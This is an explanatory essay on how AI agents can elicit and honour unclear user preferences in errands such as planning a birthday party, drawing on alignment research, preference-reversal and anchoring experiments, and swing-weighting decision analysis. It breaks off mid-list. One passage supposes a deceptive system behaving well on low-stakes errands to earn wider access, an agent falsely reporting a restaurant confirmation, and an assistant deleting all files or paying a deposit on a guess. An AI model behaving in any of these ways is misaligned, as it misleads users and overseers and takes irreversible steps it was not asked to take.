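# Eliciting and honoring unclear human preferences in everyday AI agent errands

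## What a person leaves unsaid when asking an agent to plan a party or a trip

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can search the web, write to a restaurant, fill in a booking form and pay. People give agents open-ended everyday tasks, or errands, such as planning a party, booking a trip or finding a pair of boots. The person who assigns the errand, called the user, seldom mentions everything that will decide whether the result pleases them, because they forgot some of it and have not yet worked out other parts. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want and value.

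A user might write to an agent, "Plan my sister's 40th birthday for 20 guests. The budget is £800 at most, and it could be in our garden, at a restaurant or in the village hall."

The request gives an occasion, a head count of 20, a maximum budget of £800 and three possible venues. The budget comes to £40 a guest. But even these details are incomplete, because it is unclear whether the 20 include the user and the sister, or whether the £800 has to cover the cake and the wine. At a restaurant, the cost of wine may determine whether the user can afford the venue.

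Users also entirely leave out some details they could supply in seconds, such as the date, who is vegetarian, who carries an adrenaline pen, and whether the party is a surprise. Each is an unstated wish, something that would affect the user's satisfaction but is not in the request. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of agents on shopping and travel errands, has a travel version in which someone asks for a flight to New York but forgets to give the dates, which the agent can get by asking one question.

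Mood and layout are harder to ask about. If the agent asks this user what atmosphere they want, the answer will probably be "relaxed", which fits all three venues. If it shows them photographs of one long table in the garden and a buffet in the hall with people standing in groups, they may discover a firm view, because the sister hates sitting at the head of a table. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travelers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* and heard much the same about trips. "Sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask," one traveler told them. Another had a sense of the hotel she wanted but found it too abstract to turn into search filters, so she preferred to browse until she recognized it. A constructed preference is one that forms this way, while the person is answering, looking or choosing.

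A photograph is no use for some decisions. Someone who has never hired a village hall may not know that the hire period can include setting up and sweeping the floor, so a booking from six to eleven leaves perhaps three and a half hours for the party. Until somebody explains this, the user has no opinion on how long to book.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, sort such cases using a distinction from the economics of information. People can judge "search" features, such as price, without help, but they need examples to judge "experience" features and an explanation to judge "credence" features. The researchers tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Participants answered a question about each of ten features and could ask for examples or a technical explanation first. All 25 asked for help at least once, and 44% wanted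 examples for some features and explanations for others. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small and counted any typed answer as a preference, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happier with the sweater. The more useful result for the birthday is that no feature except gender fell into the same class for everyone. A caterer could describe the right layout at once, while another user would have to see it, so an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of what to ask about and what to show.

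Users may also leave out the needs of other people. When someone plans a surprise birthday party for their sister, the sister may dread surprises, a guest may use a wheelchair, the neighbors may have a baby, and somebody in the house with the garden will be washing up at midnight. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, distinguishes principals, on whose behalf the model acts, from third parties, whose interests it should also weigh. Here the user is a principal and the sister is a third party. According to the document, the model should also respect standards that a user might not mention even when spelling out their goals. For example, few people would think to tell an agent to keep a surprise party off the calendar they share with their sister.

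A person's wishes may also conflict. There may be no restaurant that will host twenty guests on a Saturday night for £800, just as the traveler in *ACCORD* may set a budget that rules out every flight. Somebody then has to make a trade-off, accepting a worse result on one attribute (a feature on which the options differ, such as cost, noise or effort) to get a better result on another.

### From the request to a plan

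The agent has to turn the request into a specification, the list of conditions that a plan must meet. For a party, that might be 20 people, no more than £800 and one of three venues. A Wednesday set lunch at one of them, a restaurant charging £38 a head, would cost £760 and meet every condition, but half the guests would be at work. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give a travel example in which a traveler asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys an itinerary with an extremely long layover, possibly on a nonrefundable ticket.

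The agent can improve the specification by elicitation, which means finding out what the user wants by asking questions, showing options or explaining what is at stake. It can also infer the user's wishes from context or past behavior. Partway through the errand, it can check back by pausing to ask a question or get approval. Elicitation and checking back take up time the user hoped to save by handing over the errand. Inference takes none of the user's time, but the guess may be wrong.

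An agent can learn from stated preferences, which people put into words, and from revealed preferences, which their choices suggest. If the last two family parties were in restaurants, the family may like restaurants, or rain may have ruled out eating outdoors both times. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes the general problem that many different aims would make the same behavior the best one, so behavior alone cannot show which aim a person has. He adds that choices are a reliable guide only to situations that people actually encounter. An agent planning someone's 40th birthday has no earlier 40th birthday of theirs to learn from.

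### The fixed hidden utility function

Alignment researchers usually represent all this with a single mathematical model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticizes. In the model, a preference is only an ordering of two options, such as the garden over the hall. The word can also refer to different things in everyday use, since a user may like the garden best, judge the hall wiser and book the restaurant. But if the orderings are consistent enough, a number, called utility, can represent how good each outcome is for the person. In this model, a perfectly rational person always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

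Real people slip, so the usual model adds noise. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at zero the choice is random. If the restaurant is worth one unit more than the garden, and these are the only two options, a person with β = 1 picks the restaurant 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95%.

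An agent can also use the formula in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to value the restaurant one unit more than the garden or one unit less. After seeing the user choose a restaurant twice, with β = 1, it should assign an 88% probability to the first possibility. This calculation assumes that the user's values were the same for both earlier parties and will be the same for this one.

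*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, which is determined by a fixed parameter θ that only the human can see. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns from what the human does. In one example, the players make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

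Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips over staples. A human working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice at face value would probably make 90 more, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. So the human does better to make one paperclip and one staple, which gives up 0.04 on the first move but leads the robot to make 50 of each. The human has a reason to teach because the two share a reward, so nobody has to add teaching as a separate goal. This result is attractive, but it depends on the human knowing that θ is 0.52 and not 0.7, and a user with no view on layout has no such number to signal.

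Researchers still use looser versions of this picture. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from one round to the next, but it fixes the whole sequence before play begins and assumes the human always knows their current preferences. It also proves that learning optimal assistance has fundamental limits once preferences can depend on earlier rounds. That proof concerns an adversary who picks preferences to make the assistant's job hard, which hardly describes a user who starts to like the village hall after seeing a photograph. Still, the paper's guarantees don't cover cases where the help itself changes what the person wants.

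Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the standard picture treats preferences as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", and the user's preferences for the birthday fit none of those words well. The user may change their mind on seeing the hall, has no view on the layout, would find £40 a head absurd on an ordinary Tuesday, and is choosing for somebody else. Psychologists' experiments on how preferences form also cast doubt on the standard picture.

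It is less clear how much of the assumption that users already have an answer must be dropped. Saracay and colleagues keep much of it. Their model user has a target item with definite features and gradually becomes aware of them, so the answer exists before the user fully knows it. But for some questions there may be no answer until someone asks, and the way they ask may help produce one. An agent that shows the garden photograph first would then influence what the user ends up wanting.

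### Errands as a test of alignment

One reason to use errands as a test is that they isolate the problem of unstated wishes. Ellis and Huang point out that an agent can act against a person's wishes without having any preferences of its own, because the person could not fully put those wishes into words. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, a mistake that can be explained without assuming the assistant is hostile.

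The birthday has many attributes, and improving one can worsen another. The garden is free to hire but depends on the weather, while the restaurant is expensive but its staff clear up. There is also no single right plan, as Sun and colleagues note of everyday planning in general, so a tester has no answer key and must judge the plan by what this particular user cares about.

Some steps are hard or impossible to take back: paying a deposit on the hall, sending 20 invitations, letting the sister find out. Even a booking that the user could cancel tends to limit later choices, as flights and hotels do on a trip. An agent therefore needs to distinguish guesses it can correct later from those it can't. OpenAI asks its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says they should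 fill in missing details on their own while keeping real-world side effects under control, so a model should not ask about every small detail, such as which napkins to buy.

The user's remaining advantage, being able to judge the result, is less reliable than it looks. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. People's preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped them. Those questions had correct answers, so the finding does not apply directly to parties, but it is a reason to distrust ratings that users give a plan before they have experienced the result. Ratings given after the event should be better, and agents have begun to organize real events, including a party organized by an agent named Gaskell. Even then, users cannot compare the party they had with the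 evening in the village hall that they didn't have, and if the agent shaped their taste along the way, it is partly responsible for their satisfaction.

Errands are a poor test for deliberate deception by a capable system. A deceptive system would have every reason to plan a birthday party well, since the stakes are low, the user can check nearly everything and a good record earns wider access. A successful party therefore doesn't distinguish an honest agent from a patient dishonest one. An errand might expose cruder dishonesty, such as reporting a confirmation that the restaurant never sent, because the guests will find out when they arrive. Failure is more informative than success, since an agent that pays a nonrefundable deposit on a guess when it could have asked the user gives some reason to worry about how it would handle larger tasks.

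The test also does not work for decisions whose results no user can judge. Much of what works for the birthday depends on the user recognizing what they want. When the agent shows them the long table in the garden, they know at once whether it is right. A user who asks an agent to check a million lines of code for a hidden flaw has nothing comparable to look at, before or after the check.

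## Psychology experiments on whether people have settled preferences

An agent planning the sister's birthday can ask the user what an extra hour in the village hall is worth to them, but the user may not have an answer yet. *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes a range of positions on this problem. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning they already hold an opinion on almost any specific question and the researcher only has to ask it clearly. At the other end, people have a few basic values, such as wanting their family to be happy, and have to work out anything more specific when asked. In between, people have thought a question through from some angles but not others.

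The fixed hidden utility function that alignment researchers use belongs at the articulated end. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have articulated values on a question that is familiar, matters to them and that they have had time to think about. By that standard, the birthday errand covers most of the range. The user knows which of two local restaurants they prefer, and that their uncle can't eat shellfish. They may know that they want people to mingle without having considered what this means for the tables. They have probably never asked themselves whether boring eight relatives would be worse than offending two old friends by leaving them out, so they have little to go on except basic values.

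### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Someone with a settled preference should rank the same options in the same order however they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

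In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates imagined playing the bets. They chose one from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But when they had chosen it, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. This is called a preference reversal, in which the same person ranks two options one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

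Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. On average, selling prices for the long shots were $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while those for the safe bets were about right. A second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices, supported this explanation. The size of the possible loss affected which bet people chose but not what they offered, while the size of the possible win affected what they offered but not which bet they chose. Reversals were less common with buying prices, though still more common in the predicted direction than in the other.

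Careless slips may explain some of the reversals, but they can't explain why one kind was so much more common than the other. In the first experiment, people chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the reverse in 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips could produce the results with a model in which a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and misreports that preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The noisy-choice formula in alignment research is based on a similar assumption, that people have a fixed preference but make random slips. To fit the results of the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never be more than 0.25. At the nearest possible value, where p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common.

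To encourage careful answers, the third experiment had 14 men play the bets on a roulette wheel for winnings of up to $8. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time.

This kind of inconsistency can cost money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had three times chosen a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, over a long shot with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. Yet his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Someone who owned both bets could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and then buy the safe bet back for 400. That person would own both bets again and be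 150 points ahead. The researchers explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 men. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how this trick works, and two refused to change anything.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals as it applied to economics. They listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. Reversals were at least as common when people's answers determined their pay. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, who presumably had experience with gambling.

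For an errand, the explanation may matter more than the bets. Asking someone for a value in pounds seems to draw their attention to whatever is already measured in pounds. If an agent asks what a live band would be worth, the user may start from the band's fee and give too little weight to the chance that half the guests would rather talk.

### Seeing one option or two

One man in the roulette experiment said his view of the long shot's worth "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) separated this effect of comparison from the effect of choosing rather than pricing. Hsee always asked for a price and varied only whether people saw two options together or just one, which he calls the evaluation mode.

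In his first study, 116 students imagined shopping for a secondhand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary tended to offer more. This second difference was weak by itself, but the change between seeing both and seeing one was clear. Hsee's explanation is that people looking at a single option rely on the attributes they know how to judge. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

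Hsee tested this by making a difficult attribute easier to judge. In a study with 202 students, one CD changer had lower sound distortion, 0.003% against 0.01%, and the other held 20 discs instead of five. Students who saw both machines offered more for the one with better sound, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the 20-disc machine. But when Hsee told other students that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst, even those who saw only one machine offered more for the one with better sound.

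The effect can make people value a smaller set more than a larger one. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favorably than a set with the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. This happened only when they saw the sets separately. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) report such reversals in many studies.

Suppose a caterer offers one server for every ten guests. Few users will know whether that is generous, so if the agent shows them only this caterer, they will probably judge it by the photographs of the food. The agent can easily fix that by adding a second caterer or mentioning the usual range. But showing options side by side isn't always better, because a table of three caterers may persuade the user to pay for a difference that nobody would notice at the party, where there is nothing to compare it with.

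### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

An agent can detect a preference reversal because the user's two answers disagree. A harder case is a user whose answers are consistent with each other but still depend on something arbitrary.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average, while those in the highest fifth offered $56. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated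 wine above the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first valuation is open to almost any influence and later ones are consistent with it.

Keyboards have a shop price, which the students may have been trying to guess, so the next experiments used an unpleasant high-pitched noise. After 132 people heard a sample, some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. They all then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Everyone's prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, so anyone who saw only one group's answers might think they had measured a real dislike of noise in cents per second. The gap between the groups did not close over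 nine rounds, although people kept hearing the noise. It also persisted in an auction, where the bids within each group converged around that group's own arbitrary level.

The fifth experiment may matter most to an agent's designer. In it, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a different payment before pricing each one. Some considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others considered the same amounts in reverse. For the third noise, those who had started at 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents) than those who had started at 10 (45 cents), even though they had just considered 10 cents and the other group had just considered 90. If this carries over, the first figure an agent mentions for the birthday could affect what the user thinks reasonable for the venue, the food and the wine.

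The size of the effect is disputed. Three economists repeated one of the experiments and reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the number people saw and the price they named, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the business students' experiment. For openly random numbers the average was 0.21, so the number explained about 4% of the variation in prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis that covers many kinds of judgment besides prices, finds a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one when the numbers are random or when people have incentives. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that incentives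 made no discernible difference.

The keyboard prices were therefore probably an unusually strong case. That is only partly reassuring, because agents give users relevant numbers rather than random digits. An agent might write that halls like this one usually cost £300, and for numbers with some relevance to the item, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42. Some of that influence is legitimate, since the usual price is useful information, but users can't easily tell how much of their new opinion comes from the information and how much from having seen a number first.

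### Objectives that people leave off the list

All these experiments told people which attributes to consider, but a user writing to an agent has to think of them on their own. In *Generating Objectives: Can Decision Makers Articulate What They Want?*, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, such as choosing an internship. The participants then marked every relevant objective on a longer list. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of.

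If errands are similar, the birthday request may be missing about half of what the user would say they cared about, including things that matter to them. Participants in these studies weren't hiding anything, and a checklist brought the objectives out, so they may already have had these values without thinking of them. But the checklist may also have created some of the objectives. A user who sees "somewhere for older guests to sit quietly" on a checklist may recognize an old concern, or may adopt it on the spot because it would feel callous not to tick it. The importance ratings don't settle this, because people gave them after reading the list.

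### Constructed or discovered

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne (1998) drew much of this research together in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. In their account, people have limited attention and often no ready-made preference, so they construct one using whatever method suits the task. When picking a method, they try to be accurate, save effort, avoid unpleasant feelings and reach a choice they can justify. The user might weigh cost against comfort for each of three venues, but if given forty, they might rule out everything over £800 and never see the hall at £815 that includes the washing-up. The same user, with the same basic values, could therefore choose a different venue depending on how many the agent sent.

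Charles Plott, who had earlier tried to explain away preference reversals, offered the main rival account in 1996, called the discovered preference hypothesis. He accepted that people act impulsively and inconsistently when a task is new, as it is in a laboratory session. But he argued that with practice, feedback and a reason to care, their choices settle and reveal preferences they had all along.

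Some of the evidence supports Plott. Nine of the eleven men whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers once they understood the inconsistency, although the interviewer pushed harder the longer they held out, so some may have just given in. The noise experiments are worse for him, because the effect of the first number persisted despite repetition, real payment and direct experience of the thing for sale. He could reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes give people little chance to learn. That reply hardly helps with the birthday. Somebody who books a restaurant every month may well have discovered what they like in restaurants, but they plan their sister's 40th only once.

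In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson defends stable preferences with an argument based on people's experience of things more than on practice. He agrees that people construct many of their choices, particularly when trading one attribute against another. But he argues that they also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things, which may stay dormant until people experience those things. For example, a person can be unable to say how firm a pillow should be and still sleep badly on the wrong one.

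At the end of a noise experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 90 students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Digits from their social security numbers had strongly affected how much payment they asked for, but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise. Students with digits in the lower half asked for $3.55 on average, and those in the upper half asked for $5.76. Perhaps people knew how much they disliked the noise but not how to put a dollar value on it.

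People's answers also shift when no money is involved. In a later experiment, 59 people tried both the noise and a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, then chose between them. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162. The broad ranking seems to hold, while the amount of one thing people will trade for another changes. Even the ranking may be less stable for activities than for noises. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec question whether people can always tell if a familiar activity is pleasant. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who makes whitewashing a fence look like a treat.

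On this evidence, the two sides are partly talking about different things, and an agent could use both accounts. The sister's dislike of sitting at the head of the table looks inherent, as does the user's discomfort in loud rooms, which a visit to the restaurant on a busy night would bring out. But the user seems more likely to construct an answer when asked how many pounds, or how much extra travel for the guests, a quieter room is worth. Decision analysts have methods for constructing such answers carefully. Similarly, a traveler may reliably hate early starts but have no fixed idea of how much to pay to avoid one.

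### A change of mind, or noise

Suppose the user tells the agent on Monday that they want the garden, and on Thursday that they want the hall. They may have reconsidered, or they may have been tired on one of those days.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this problem with weightier decisions. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life years gained. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them.

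When people compared the same two patients again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed it least often when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. They changed it more often when they found the comparison hard, considered more features or thought for longer, though the link with thinking time was weaker. Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the changes are not just random.

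That inference is weaker than it looks, because a fixed preference plus noise also predicts more changes on hard comparisons. Hard comparisons are those with small gaps in utility. In the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, a person with a fixed preference gives the less preferred answer 20% of the time when the gap is 1.4 units and 6% of the time when it is 2.75.

Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence that changes in people's answers aren't just noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation between agreement and time apart was small (−0.12), but noise that stays the same from day to day should produce no trend. Some people also came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them,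 as Bettman, Luce and Payne would expect, or getting bored and taking shortcuts. An AI system would have reason to follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone, even over several sessions, why a person changed, and need to collect people's reasons too.

An agent on an errand has far less to go on than 60 comparisons a session, but it can ask the user why they switched. If the user says on Thursday that the forecast is bad, or that their mother can't manage the garden steps, the agent learns something it couldn't tell from the switch alone. If they say "I don't know, the hall just seems nicer", it may be worth waiting a day before paying the deposit. If the two wishes still conflict, deciding which one the agent ought to serve is a moral question as well as a statistical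 one.

### From bets and noises to a party

Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair nearly equal average value, and Hsee set an attribute that is hard to judge against one that is easy. Such tests can show that a single fixed utility function fails to describe how people answer, but not how often it fails on an ordinary errand, where one venue may be better in nearly every way and any sensible question would reveal it. Reversals are also easiest to produce when the wrong choice loses little. A person who wavers between two bets worth $3.95 and $3.94 loses about a cent on average by picking the wrong one, and outside a laboratory hardly anyone would exploit the reversal by repeatedly trading the bets with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not insist that the behavior was irrational, since rough methods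 save effort and may lead to results nearly as good as the best ones.

A user planning a party has days to think, can talk to their family and remembers earlier parties, which should make their answers steadier than answers about a bet. But a party has dozens of attributes, many of them unfamiliar, compared with four numbers for a bet, and this could make the answers less steady. The participants, most of them students, were also choosing for themselves or for imaginary strangers, so none of them had to guess what a sister would enjoy and then face her afterwards.

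The largest gap in these experiments is that they compared people's answers but did not measure their later satisfaction, such as whether those who chose the larger dictionary were happier with it than those who chose the intact one. The experiments therefore give an agent good reason to expect that the way it asks will affect what the user says, but much less help in deciding which way of asking leads to the better party.

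## How decision analysts help people work out what they want

Decision analysis is a set of methods for making decisions when goals conflict and outcomes are uncertain. Governments and companies have used it for questions such as energy policy, usually with an analyst who interviews the people whose values are at stake. The analyst breaks a hard question, such as which venue is best, into smaller questions that people find easier to answer. An agent could take the user through a short version of this process.

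### Objectives before options

In the birthday request, the user names three venues without saying why. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, thinks most people approach decisions this way, listing options first and only then asking what they want from them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, he calls this order backward, because options matter only as ways of getting what a person cares about. In his alternative, value-focused thinking, people start from what they care about and use it to come up with options, moving back and forth between the two. If the user says that the sister should get to talk to everyone and that nobody should spend the evening driving, the agent might suggest a place that wasn't on the list, such as an aunt's house near the station.

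Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) see the gaps in people's own lists of objectives as a reason to work on objectives first. An agent could ask the user for a list and then suggest additions.

Some items on the list will be ends, and others will only be means to them. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline, where preventing accidents is a means to avoiding deaths, environmental damage and costs. An analyst who scored a plan on accidents as well as on those effects would count the same harm twice. For the birthday, "near the station" is a means to short journeys, and the agent can find this out by asking why it matters. The agent should stop asking why before the answers become too broad to guide the choice. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision can be a means in another. Easy conversation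 is a means to a happy sister, but "a happy sister" doesn't help anyone choose between a garden and a hall.

### Ranges and swings

Suppose the user ends up with three objectives: low cost, short journeys and ease of talking. The agent needs a scale for each, with a worst and a best level. The cost scale could run from £800, the most the user will spend, down to £400, the price of food and wine in the garden. If the average guest would travel for 60 minutes to the garden, 20 to the restaurant and 10 to the hall, the travel scale could run from 60 minutes down to 10. Ease of talking has no natural unit, so the user might score it after a visit, from 0 for having to shout over music to 1 for hearing everyone at the table without effort.

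Each venue then gets a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute. If the hall costs £600 with food, it is halfway along the cost scale and scores 0.5, while a £700 restaurant lunch scores 0.25. These scores are right only if every pound matters equally to the user, which the agent should check. The user may mind the last £100 much more than the first.

To set the weights, the agent describes an imaginary party that is as bad as possible on all three scales. It costs £800, guests travel for an hour and they can't hear each other. The agent asks which scale the user would most like to move from worst to best. Say the user picks cost, which gets 100 points. The user then rates the other two improvements against it, giving 60 points to travel and 40 to talking. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

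This method is called swing weighting. It improves on asking "how important is cost?" because the user judges a definite change, here a saving of £400. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) illustrates the problem with that kind of question using a job seeker who says salary matters most, yet would never take a worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks.

### Adding up the venues

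The usual way to combine the scores is the additive model, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is how option x does on attribute i, vᵢ turns that into a score from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1.

| Venue | Cost (0.5) | Travel (0.3) | Talking (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
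| Garden | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Restaurant | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.465 |
| Village hall | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The hall wins, but only by 0.01. If the user had given travel 50 points instead of 60, the garden would have won, about 0.69 to 0.65. The two venues tie when travel gets 58 points, and few people could say whether they meant 57 or 59.

The restaurant scores below the hall on all three attributes, so no set of weights could make it win. Asking the user more about it would waste time unless the list omits something the restaurant does well, such as clearing up afterwards. The weight for talking is also unlikely to change the result, since it would have to rise from 40 points to more than 50 before the garden won. If the agent can ask only one more question about weights, it should ask about travel.

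The agent can ask that question without mentioning points. It can say that the hall costs £200 more than the garden, saves the average guest 50 minutes and is slightly worse for talking, then ask which party the user would rather give. This also avoids asking for a price, which drew people's attention to the money in the experiments on bets.

A close result alone doesn't justify bothering the user. One point on these scales is worth £4, so if travel really deserves 50 points, booking the hall loses the user only 8 points, or £32. The question is worth asking if the user's answer could plausibly be anything from 20 points to 90. Booking the hall would lose the user the equivalent of £152 if the answer were 20, and booking the garden would lose them £128 if it were 90.

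Before paying a deposit, the agent should also ask which venue the user would pick without any arithmetic. If the answer disagrees with a clear result from the model, the user may have thought of something that isn't in the table, such as who will wash up, or may be ignoring something that is. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, favor judging the parts over judging the whole, because people who judge something complex all at once tend to use fewer considerations than they think they do. For a party, the agent can point out the disagreement and ask about it. A user who replies "I know it's an hour away, but she loves that garden" has supplied an attribute that was missing from the table.

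### When adding is the wrong rule

The additive model assumes that how much one attribute matters does not depend on the levels of the others. This assumption easily fails for parties. Good wine is worth a lot if the guests can walk home and much less if they all have to drive, but it adds the same amount to an additive score either way. Pöyhönen writes that the assumption often fails and that most analysts never check it. Gregory and colleagues advise analysts to probe for such cases, partly because they can reveal an attribute that nobody has mentioned, which in this example might be getting home safely.

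Adding up scores also lets any strength make up for any weakness. If a guest who uses a wheelchair can't get into the garden, a low price doesn't compensate, so the agent should remove that venue before scoring begins. The opposite mistake is to treat every condition in the request as absolute. People tend to write requests as separate cutoffs but judge whole options by weighing strengths against weaknesses (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, tests agents that show users plans to expose such trade-offs.

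The table also leaves out the weather. Suppose rain would cut the garden's total to 0.3. If the scores can serve as utilities, the agent can average the wet and dry totals, weighting each by its probability. Even with travel at 50 points, which favors the garden, the hall again scores higher if the chance of rain is above about 11%. A long-range forecast may therefore be more useful than a more exact weight for travel, and it takes none of the user's time.

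### What makes one way of asking better than another

If asking helps to produce the answer, the agent can't judge a method by whether it uncovers the user's true weight for travel, because the user may not have had one. Gregory and colleagues faced this problem with the surveys economists were using to put a price on environmental damage, typically by asking people how much they would pay to prevent or repair it. They argued that people hold strong values about such things but do not store them in dollars. In one study they cite, people rated how serious various causes of death were compared with a standard loss to society. The ratios they gave were almost the same whether the standard was $10,000 or $1 million, so the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100.

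They concluded that someone designing such a survey should work like an architect, building a value that people can defend, and not like an archaeologist digging up one that already exists. Since they had no true value to compare the result with, they proposed five standards for the process:

- It should deal with the many separate things people value.
- It should give people little reason to refuse to answer.
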